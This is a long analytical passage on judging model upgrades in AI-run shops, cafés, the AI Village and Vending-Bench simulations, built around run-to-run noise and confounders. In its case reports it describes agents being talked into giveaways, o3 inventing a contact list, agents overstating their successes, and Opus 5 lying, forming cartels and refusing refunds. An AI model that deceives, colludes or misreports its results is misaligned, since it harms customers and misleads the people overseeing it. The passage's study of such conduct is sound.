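The *run effect* is the same for every decision in a run. It includes lasting consequences of chance, such as the choice of supplier. Its standard deviation between runs, *s*, measures the run-level noise. The *decision noise* is independent for each decision and has standard deviation σ.

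When an analyst averages the results of *T* decisions, the decision noise partly cancels out and its variance falls to σ²/*T*. The run effect does not cancel out, because it is the same every time. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the run's average result is

√(*s*² + σ²/*T*)

With *s* = 1 and σ = 5, the standard deviation is 1.41 after 25 decisions and about 1.0 after 2,500. Making the run a hundred times as long reduces it by less than a third, and adding more decisions can't bring it below 1. Four separate runs of 25 decisions each, 100 in total, would reduce it to 0.71.

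An analyst who overlooks the run effect will be far too confident. Treating the 2,500 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 5 ÷ √2,500, or 0.1, a tenth of the true standard error.

Estimating *s*, the standard deviation of run effects, requires more than one run, because within a single run a lucky run effect raises every result equally, just as a better model would. Two runs give only a very rough estimate. If run effects are normally distributed and the runs are long, the 95% confidence interval for *s* extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two runs, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten.

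Longer runs still help when decision noise is large. In the same example, detecting a true gain of 0.5 takes about 126 runs per version if each run has 25 decisions, and about 63 if each has 2,500. Longer runs also help if run effects fade. A shop that chooses a new supplier every six months makes four such choices in two years, so good and bad luck can partly cancel out. But the effect of early luck can also grow. If two identical shops reinvest their profits and grow by 5% a month, an initial lead of $100 becomes $322 after two years.

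### Identical starts and different outcomes

The *Pólya urn* is a simple mathematical model of early luck. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Each red draw makes further red draws more likely.

The first two draws are both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, both blue with probability 1/3, and one of each with probability 1/3. More generally, after *T* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *T* is equally likely. Over time the share of red balls approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Two urns that start out identical have a 64% chance of ending up with shares of red balls more than 20 percentage points apart.

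After *T* draws from the urn, the variance of the share of red draws is 1/12 + 1/(6*T*), which has the same form as the formula for a run. The first term is the run-level noise. Going from 25 draws to 2,500 lowers the standard deviation only from 30 percentage points to 29. Someone who watched a single urn would see a very stable share and might wrongly conclude that the urn had favoured one colour from the start.

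Early luck matters less when the urn starts with more balls. With ten of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is about 11 percentage points instead of 29. Similarly, a shop with hundreds of regular customers may depend less on its next few sales than a new shop does.

A similar process occurs when people can see what others have chosen. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online experiment, often called Music Lab, in which 14,341 participants could download unfamiliar songs. Some participants chose without seeing other people's choices. Others were placed in one of several parallel "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds offered the same songs, but their song rankings differed.

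Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible. By analogy, a much better model version would probably succeed in most histories, but the ranking of two similar versions could depend on early luck. The researchers could measure this unpredictability because they ran several worlds, any one of which would have produced what looked like an ordinary ranking of the songs.

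### What a new version inherits

When a company upgrades the model running an existing business, the new version takes over an *inherited state*: the stock, staff, reputation, debts and memory files that the old version left. This happened when an AI-run café in Stockholm changed its model. The new version may get the credit or blame for the old version's decisions.

Suppose an old version reports a profit of $1,500 in its last quarter, but $1,200 of the stock it bought turns out to be unsaleable. The new version writes off that stock in its first quarter, so reported profit falls 80% to $300. Charging the loss to the version that bought the stock changes the profits to $300 for the old version and $1,500 for the new one.

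A careful stocktake on the day of the upgrade would prevent this error, but reputation is harder to value. For example, the old version might have attracted customers with generous discounts. Those customers would raise sales under the new version for a while, then complain when the discounts end. Waiting a few months before judging the new version reduces the influence of what it inherited, but gives confounders more time to affect the results.

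Memory files and other records can also affect how well a new model version works. Agents in the AI Village, a public project in which several models pursue long-term goals, have had trouble with their memory. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of inherited records by stopping agents partway through a task and letting GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point with different versions of the record.

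In one test, agents filled in a plan, such as a weekly menu, and the researchers chose 319 cases in which the first agent had entered something wrong. New models then continued the same unfinished work from different versions of the record. With the original record, they got 50% of the next two or three outstanding entries right. This fell to 44% when the record falsely showed that the first agent had entered the correct value. It rose to 66% when a note described the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful information.

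The second test involved everyday applications such as email. The researchers varied both whether an earlier change was actually in the database and whether the record reported that it had succeeded. The new models completed these shares of tasks:

| State of the database | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| The change is present | 49% | 38% |

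In both rows, the models did better with the accurate record. False reports of failure also led to duplicated work. When the earlier step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of cases after a false report of failure and in 4% after an accurate report of success. In a shop, the same mistake could lead the owner to pay a supplier twice.

The researchers created these mismatches themselves, and most attempts at the planning task ran out of steps, so the exact effects may not carry over to real businesses. But records can also be wrong without tampering. In 393 of the 1,074 original planning attempts that agents declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's own record listed as successfully entered. In the everyday applications, all 72 changes that the record listed as successful were present, so the frequency of such errors depends heavily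 on the task.

A new version can also inherit bad behavior from an old one. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models in a simulated stock-trading task mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it, but often drifted when they continued from a weaker agent's history. Among the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A new version that does well on fixed tests may therefore do worse in a shop that an older version has been running. The owner could clear the old memory files when upgrading, but that would add another confounder.

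## Case reports: AI-run shops and the AI Village

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, created several of the best-known live deployments. It set up Project Vend with Anthropic, and in spring 2026 it opened the Andon Market shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm. A separate organisation, AI Digest, runs the AI Village.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes its method as "iteratively building and deploying" autonomous organisations to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. The company does not run its businesses mainly to compare model versions. Its method involves repairing faults as soon as they appear, but measuring an upgrade requires leaving everything else unchanged until the comparison is over. Andon Labs also has commercial ties to the developers whose models it deploys, because its main business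 is testing models for them before release, as Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports.

### Project Vend

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran the office shop alone, using Claude Sonnet 3.7. It lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked it into offering discounts, giving items away and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, which used Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, Claudius reliably found products and set prices that left a margin. The table lists what changed during the project and how Anthropic judges each change.

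| Change | Possible effect on profit | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude versions | Better decisions in general | No separate estimate |
| A rule to check prices and delivery times before answering a request | Higher, more realistic prices | Among the most effective changes |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory | Fewer sales at a loss | Intended to prevent such sales |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Fewer unpaid orders | Reduced the risk from dishonest customers |
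| An AI manager | Fewer discounts but more refunds | Little help, possibly harmful |
| A second agent for custom merchandise | New products, many of them profitable | More successful than the manager |
| Customers tired of asking for deals | Fewer sales at a loss | Helped |

The rule about checking prices is the strongest alternative to the new models as an explanation for the improvement. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, but in the second, its instructions made it research both first. Sonnet 3.7 might have achieved much of the same gain with this rule. Running Sonnet 3.7 for a few weeks with the new instructions and tools would have helped to test this, but Anthropic does not report doing so. It kept changing the system throughout and writes that there is no "completely clean demarcation" between the phases.

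The AI manager, Seymour Cash, shows how a single measure can mislead. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

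Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations, which alone can make loss-making weeks rarer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop's weekly profits are normally distributed with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $100. It loses money in about 31% of weeks. Four such shops with independent results have a combined mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $200, so together they lose money in only about 16% of weeks, although no shop has improved. Pooling has this effect only when the average shop is profitable, so more shops like the one in the first phase would have made loss-making weeks more common. However, a new location with easier customers could have made the total positive without any improvement in San Francisco.

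Some failures continued despite all the changes. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted on a name for the manager, and then announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive. These incidents are easier to interpret than the profits because they show that the newer models, tools and instructions, even together, were not enough to prevent such failures.

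### The newsroom test

Anthropic's staff gradually lost interest in tricking Claudius. To find more weaknesses, Anthropic put the agent in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let reporters try the setups from both phases. The reporters found creative ways to get free goods. Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* calls the result the failure of the "socialist" vending machine.

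The newsroom offered a fairer comparison than the office because the same group of people could try both setups. But the setups differed in scaffold as well as model, and Anthropic does not report separate results for each, such as how often each gave goods away.

The reporters' experience could also distort the comparison. If they tried the older setup first, they could use what they had learned against the newer one, making it look worse than it was. Randomly assigning separate groups of reporters to the two setups would avoid this if the groups didn't share their tricks. One machine per group would still be a small experiment, because a single trick that spreads through a newsroom can empty the machine.

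An agent can lose money in the newsroom and still make a profit in the office. Reporters looking for a story put more pressure on it than colleagues buying snacks, so the two settings test different abilities. A version could get better at ordinary sales without becoming harder to deceive, and Anthropic's account of the second phase describes roughly this pattern.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed and hired staff, and commissioned a mural, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). The stock includes books, candles, board games and clothing.

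Early accounts of the shop's finances conflict. At the end of April 2026, Business Today described it as "reportedly profitable", but RetailOwner's *When an AI agent opens a new store* puts its total revenue at only $2,000. That could hardly cover a San Francisco lease and paid staff, so the claim of profitability is probably wrong or leaves out major costs.

*On Running a Real Business*, a text in Luna's voice, reports after 13 days that revenue is growing and that the shop has started a book club. This is weak evidence about performance. Total revenue rises with every sale, and a new shop's daily revenue can easily rise from a first day close to zero. Claude agents in the AI Village have also exaggerated their achievements, so an agent's description of its own success is a poor substitute for financial accounts.

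Andon Labs' co-founder Axel Backlund told reporters that Luna could do the basic tasks, such as buying goods and setting reasonable prices, but might lack something "more strategic". If he is right, a newer model could do better on tests of the separate tasks and still fail to make the shop profitable. The opening figures cannot show whether any later version made the shop profitable. To show that, Andon Labs would have to publish the date of each model change, along with weekly sales, rent, wages and the cost of running the model.

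### Andon Café under Gemini

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 with human baristas and an AI agent called Mona as manager. Mona ran on Google's Gemini, and its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the operational details itself. According to Business Today, it woke up about every 30 minutes to review its tasks, answer messages and make decisions.

The café attracted 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on the news agency AFP. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, citing a 4 May post by Andon Labs, reports more than $4,000 in revenue over the first fourteen days. Mona had also sold a sponsor 300 free coffees for $952 and a start-up the name of a pastry for $317. If the $4,000 includes both deals, they made up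 nearly a third of it, and the café could not count on repeating them.

The Associated Press reported in May, in a story carried by PBS as *The barista is human*, that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods since opening. But by then it had used more than $16,000 of its budget of about $21,000, according to Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Andon Labs' staff hoped that this mostly reflected setup costs. They may have been right, because Mona's first task list included a $13,000 deposit. If that money came from the budget, it would account for most of the spending, and it wouldn't be a loss if it was refundable.

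But Mona's ordering was plainly bad. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' own description of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on Mona's limited *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an order had dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account. If she is right, the scaffold was partly at fault. Showing Mona a list of past orders before every purchase might have helped as much as a new model, just as showing Claudius its purchase costs may have helped.

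The café's accounts also leave out the trouble it caused other people. When Mona made mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. It also sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating without having seen the street, and the police returned it for revision. Willison objects that none of these people had agreed to take part. A new version could save suppliers and officials a great deal of time without changing the café's profit.

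### Andon Café after the change of model

Some time between early May and mid-June, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model behind Mona, the AI that runs a Stockholm café. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that a barista thought the company wanted to see how differently the new model would manage the business. A screen in the café tracked Mona's results from 15 March. When Nextgov/FCW visited less than three months later, the screen showed that the starting stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 kronor (roughly $1,700).

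This stake is larger than the $21,000 in earlier press reports. The accounting may differ, or Andon Labs may have added money in between. If it added money, the balance on the screen doesn't show all of the later losses. Either way, most of the money had gone while Gemini was in charge, so the 94% loss on the screen does not measure GPT-5.5's performance.

By November, the café was doing worse. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). If each of the 50 to 80 daily customers in April made a separate purchase, sales had fallen by more than 80%. Running an agent that wakes every half hour costs about the same however many customers come, so the cost takes up a larger share of revenue as sales fall. The cost also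 depends on the model's price, so a new version could change the café's profit even if it made the same decisions.

There are at least four explanations for the decline.

The barista Kajetan Grzelczak, who had worked under both models, said that Mona used to be flexible and undemanding, but that after the model change it checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. One person's memory is weak evidence, especially since he knew about the change, but a manager's habits reflect the model more directly than sales do. Kenh14's Vietnamese article *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much went to waste. By November, according to the article, the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and groups of office workers and families walked out at lunchtime. The article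 gets the café's starting date wrong, so its other details may also be unreliable, but Nextgov/FCW had already found most of the menu unavailable in June.

If this is correct, a decision made under an OpenAI model probably reduced sales, but that does not show that Gemini would have done better. Gemini had ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes in response to the same waste.

**Opening novelty** could explain the decline in sales. An AI-run café attracts visitors who come once out of curiosity, and journalists from several countries had written about this one by May. In that case, sales would have fallen under any manager. This fits the size of the decline well, because many of the first customers may never have intended to become regulars.

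**Season.** The first figures come from April and the last from November, when few people in Stockholm want to sit outside, so the café lost the use of the outdoor seating Mona had obtained a permit for. Bad weather alone seems unlikely to reduce a café's sales by 80%, since people also buy coffee in winter, but it could have added to the other causes.

**Inherited state.** GPT-5.5 took over Gemini's suppliers, staff and unused stock, along with an account that Gemini had largely emptied. A manager with little cash has a good reason to avoid food that might spoil. The decision to stop buying pastries may therefore have been partly a response to Gemini's losses, although Mona's reported reason was waste.

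Daily records could help separate these explanations, because each implies a different pattern. If novelty was the main cause, sales should have been falling steadily before the change of model. A seasonal decline should also appear in the sales of nearby cafés. If the missing food caused most of the decline, sales should have dropped soon after the pastries disappeared, mostly at lunchtime. And if a shortage of cash caused the cautious ordering, Mona should have started buying food again after receiving more money.

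Novelty and the lack of food explain the low sales better than the other two causes, but no published figures show how much each contributed. Kenh14 reports that Andon Labs upgraded Mona to a newer OpenAI model to help the café through the winter. This may refer to the switch to GPT-5.5 or to a later upgrade, so the November results might come from more than one model version. The results show that replacing Gemini was not enough to make this café profitable, but not whether GPT-5.5 ran it better or worse than Gemini would have.

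### Two fundraisers in the AI Village

In the AI Village, each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and shares a group chat with the others. Between April and December 2025, the organisers gave 19 models 16 open-ended goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the results as existence proofs rather than controlled measurements.

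The first goal that brought in much money was a charity fundraiser in spring 2025. The agents raised about $2,000, most of it through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026, the organisers repeated the goal for a similar number of hours with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that these agents raised only $510.

She attributes the fall mainly to lower public interest. In 2025, people used the agents' chat to prompt and help them, and donations came mainly from people who followed along. By the second fundraiser, only agents could use the chat. The first result therefore came from agents with human helpers and an involved audience, while the second came from agents working largely on their own. An AI-run fundraiser was also less novel by then, because many people were using agents at work.

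The agents' previous task may also have mattered. They had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the village, and they then aimed most of their promotion at other AI systems rather than at people. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten Twitter followers, while Sonnet 3.7 had gained hundreds the year before. Closing the chat does not explain these choices, which look like poor fundraising whether they came from the models themselves or from the habits and memories they brought from the week before.

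The money raised can be written as a product:

money raised = people reached × share who donate × average donation

Suppose the agents reached 10,000 people in 2025 and 2,000 in 2026 (both figures are invented). They would have raised 20 cents per person in 2025 and about 26 cents in 2026, so the newer agents would look better at persuading people to give. If they had instead reached 5,000 people in 2026, they would have raised only about 10 cents per person that year and would look worse.

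Dividing by the audience is not entirely fair either, because attracting an audience is part of a fundraiser's job. Agents that promote their campaign badly and reach only a few loyal supporters could still raise a lot per person. It would be better to divide by the number of people following the village before each fundraiser began, which the campaign could not have affected.

The two changes that Tekofsky emphasises would both reduce donations, so the agents could have improved even though they raised less. In Project Vend, most of the other changes would raise profit and could account for the whole increase without any contribution from the models. If the 2026 agents had raised more than $2,000 despite the closed chat and the faded novelty, that would have been stronger evidence of improvement than the profits of Anthropic's shop.

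Tekofsky considers it obvious that the 2025 agents were not better fundraisers. She points out that the newer ones made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. These show that the newer agents were better at using a computer, but they are evidence of better fundraising only if they attracted donors. Her confidence rests mostly on what she knows about the models from elsewhere. That is reasonable when a single result is so hard to interpret, but it also means that the fundraiser adds little evidence that the models improved.

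The organisers of the village could run a better comparison, since retired agents can return with their memories intact. If the models from 2025 were still available, the organisers could have the old and new models run separate fundraisers in the same weeks, with the chat closed for both. The two teams would compete for some of the same donors, but season and novelty would be the same for both.

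### Old and new agents at the same time

In a review of 2025, Tekofsky claims that agents from late in the year substantially outperformed those from the spring. The review's clearest numbers compare Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament, compared with eight for Sonnet 3.7. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet 3.7 made eight.

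These comparisons are better controlled than those from the fundraisers and the shops, because both models worked towards the same goal over the same period with the same general scaffold. Neither the season nor public interest can explain the gap. The village can make such comparisons because it keeps some old agents running after new ones arrive, which a shop with a single manager cannot do.

The counts are small. If the two agents had worked at the same underlying rate and the matches were independent, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8, in either direction, would occur about 21% of the time. The corresponding figure for the exhibits is about 8%. The two goals together give a split of 33 to 16, and a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so adding the museum results strengthens the case considerably.

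The 2% is too low, however, because the events within each goal were not independent. An agent that finds a quick way to publish one exhibit can use it for all the others, and an agent that struggles with a chess website may lose time in every match. If such shared causes doubled the variance of the difference, a split of 33 to 16 would occur about 9% of the time. Tekofsky also picked these two examples from a year with 16 goals. If she picked them because the gaps were large, the true average gap is probably smaller.

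Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 also differ in more than age. Opus and Sonnet are separate lines of Claude models, so an Opus and a Sonnet of the same age might have shown part of the same difference. The village also had only one instance of each model, with one set of memories. By the end of the year, Sonnet 3.7 had been running there for months, while Opus 4.5 had been added recently. Tekofsky acknowledges that with one instance per model, it is impossible to separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of that instance's memory.

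Her example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded repeated faults while trying to sell T-shirts and came to expect that the next failed click would be a fault too. In AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agent complains about a "Publish" button that did not respond and a drawing program that kept opening. According to an editor's note, most of these problems were Gemini's own mistakes, although its terminal had a real fault at one point. A fresh copy of the same model might have clicked correctly the first time and never formed the expectation. Running several copies with empty memories would show how often the expectation develops.

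More output also doesn't always mean better work. In the chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used the chess program Stockfish instead of choosing their own moves, so the number of matches reflects speed rather than skill at chess. In 2026, Opus agents wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for AI agents, which would look like a great success if judged by the number of comments rather than their quality.

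The counts are moderate evidence that Opus 4.5 worked faster in the village than Sonnet 3.7. The organisers, who watched both models for weeks, had the same impression, but readers can check the counts more easily.

### Failures that stopped and tasks that became possible

The village's stronger evidence of improvement is that later models avoided specific failures seen in earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours of everyone's time. It also regularly neglected its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. Tekofsky reports that the later GPT-5.2 did neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for days as if it were trapped and published a plea for help, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks without showing distress.

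The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances each new agent had to fail. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so it could have worked on only a few goals before the end of the year. If it completed three goals without inventing a resource, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still 63% per goal. A failure that used to occur in nearly every goal would probably have appeared in those three, but one that used to occur in a third of goals could easily have been absent by chance.

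The organisers also prevented some failures. They removed o3 after it had given false information for months, which made the group more reliable without any improvement in the other models. After Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. If such emails then stop, the new instruction is at least as good an explanation as a new model.

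Old failures can return in a different form. GPT-5.4 no longer went idle like GPT-4o or repeated itself like GPT-4.1, but it repeatedly searched the village's history. Gemini 3.1 listed conversations that it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The list began as a sensible note about unproductive threads and became more dramatic when the agent condensed its memory. An observer who counted only hours spent on spreadsheets and pleas for help would conclude that the failures had stopped. The organisers could prevent this mistake by defining failure broadly before the new version arrives, for example as any hour that does not advance the assigned goal.

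It is easier to establish that agents succeeded at something than that they have stopped failing in a particular way. At the café, Mona arranged electricity and internet, hired baristas and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. In the village, agents organised an event that 23 people attended in a San Francisco park. They also designed an experiment and recruited 39 people for it, but it had no control group.

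People could help the agents in all of these deployments. Anthropic's shop needed humans to stock the shelves and approve purchases, and a member of Andon Labs' staff looked after the café's till and technical equipment. The village's event took place while people could still help in the chat. The successes therefore show what agents can do with human help, and a later version that achieves the same outcome with less help has improved.

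A first success also doesn't show which model version first had an ability, because older versions may never have had the chance to use it. For example, nobody had given Sonnet 3.7 a café to run. *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), published on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that an AI agent in San Francisco dismissed a human employee in 2026. The dismissal shows that an agent can make such a decision and have people carry it out, but not whether an older model would have done the same. Researchers can study that by replaying the situation with several versions.

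## Repeated simulations and replayed decisions

Researchers can restart a simulated shop from the same first morning with the same money, as often as their budget allows. They can't go back to April 2026 and reopen the Stockholm café with a different model in charge. By running one version several times in simulation, they can measure its run-level noise, which they can't do with a single live shop. They can then run a second version just as often to see whether the gap between the two is larger than that noise.

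Researchers can also start from a real deployment. In a *replay*, they save what the agent could see just before a decision, give it to several model versions, and compare their decisions.

### A vending machine run five times

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending machine business that Andon Labs built as a test. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up products, emails wholesalers and places orders, while a helper agent stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

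A language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets normal daily sales, a reference price and a *price elasticity*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −1.5, charging 10% more than the reference price cuts sales by about 15%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

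Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person play once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
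| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money, but only three of its five runs ended above the starting $500. In one run it sold nothing. Someone who saw only that run would have concluded that the model could not operate a vending machine.

Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine, although the delivery could come later in the day. The helper reported an error. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations.

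In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of using its tools, and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. One exception was a Gemini 2.0 Flash run that stalled for hundreds of messages before the agent noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

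The agents could see only the most recent part of their history, but filling up this memory does not explain the collapses. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory filled up, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Misreading one delivery could decide the result of a whole run, so such mistakes add random variation between runs.

### Which gaps exceed the spread

The published figures imply a minimum spread between Sonnet's runs. Its worst run ended at $476, and one other ended at $500 or less. Since all five runs averaged $2,218, the remaining three must have averaged at least $3,371. The standard deviation across all five runs was therefore at least $1,580. The same reasoning gives at least $300 for o3-mini, which made money in four of its five runs.

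The two models' averages differ by $1,311. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is at least

√(1,580² ÷ 5 + 300² ÷ 5) ≈ $720

The gap is therefore at most 1.8 standard errors. With so few runs and such unequal noise, a standard t-test requires a gap of about 2.7 standard errors for significance at the 5% level. Sonnet may well have been better at managing the shop, but these ten runs are not enough to establish it. If the true gap were as large as the observed one, detecting it with 80% power would take at least 12 runs per model.

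A company with one real machine per model would have had even less evidence. If we pair each of Sonnet's five runs with each of o3-mini's, o3-mini does better in at least eight of the 25 pairings, because Sonnet lost money or broke even in two runs and o3-mini made money in four. A company that compared one run of each would therefore have picked o3-mini, the model with the lower average, at least 32% of the time.

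The averages of lower-ranked models can depend on a single lucky run. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without a sale, and the fifth sold all of its roughly 445 units. If the model's true success rate is one in five, another batch of five runs would contain no successes 33% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Without any change to the model, its average could fall to about its starting balance with no successes, or rise to roughly $660 with two, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

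The comparison with the human is also uneven. The human ranks first by worst run but, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge, had only one run, while each model had five and therefore more chances to do badly.

Simulation also lets researchers change only one part of the scaffold at a time, which Anthropic did not do in Project Vend. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with a smaller and a larger memory, and the agents with the larger memory did worse. Removing the daily fee did not increase sales, because the agents tended to wait for the next day instead of working. These results come from five runs per setting, so they are better for showing that a larger memory doesn't guarantee higher profits than for estimating how much it reduces them.

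### Newer versions and changed rules

The first Vending-Bench limited the number of messages rather than days, so a model that did more each day had fewer days to earn money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' revised version, in which each run lasts a full simulated year and some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent. The main score is still an average over five runs.

A newer version does not always score higher. Gizmodo reports that Andon Labs found Claude Opus 4.6 exceptional at the task but got worse results from the later Opus 4.8. The reported explanation is that Anthropic had removed training focused on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents. If that is right, the lower score reflects a deliberate change in a narrow skill and does not show that Opus 4.8 is worse at writing software. Chance could also reverse the ranking of two neighbouring versions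 if runs still vary as much as they did in 2025.

In another test, several agents run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure cannot be compared with the $2,218 from 2025 because the rules, length and competition all differ. GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so the same Opus 5 could finish with a different balance against a rival that keeps its agreements.

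A high balance can also come from behaviour that no owner would want. According to Andon Labs' announcement, quoted by Gizmodo, Opus 5 made more money in the simulation than any other model, but also lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. A real shop that did this could lose its customers or face prosecution. Unless the simulation includes those consequences, a more ruthless version of a model will look like an improvement.

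### Five simulated societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) reports a simulation with much larger differences between models. The researchers placed ten agents in a virtual town where they could trade, vote on rules, steal from each other and set fire to buildings. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The researchers ran five of these towns for 15 days each, from the same starting conditions. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture.

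| World | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 58 proposals, no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes accumulated throughout |
| Mixed | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, but no votes |

Fortune (2026) described the outcomes as wildly different. These differences are stronger evidence about the models the more often each world would turn out the same way again. One fire or one vote affects all ten agents in a world, so they are not ten independent tests. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. They do not report the number of runs or how much the figures varied, and they warn against using the results to rank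 models.

The repeats matter most for the starkest contrast, between Claude's town and Grok's. If "several" means three runs of each, and Claude's town survived every time while Grok's collapsed every time, two equally stable models would produce such a perfect split by chance 10% of the time. With four runs of each, they would do so 3% of the time. A handful of runs with such consistent results would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a difference, whereas a single run of each would show very little.

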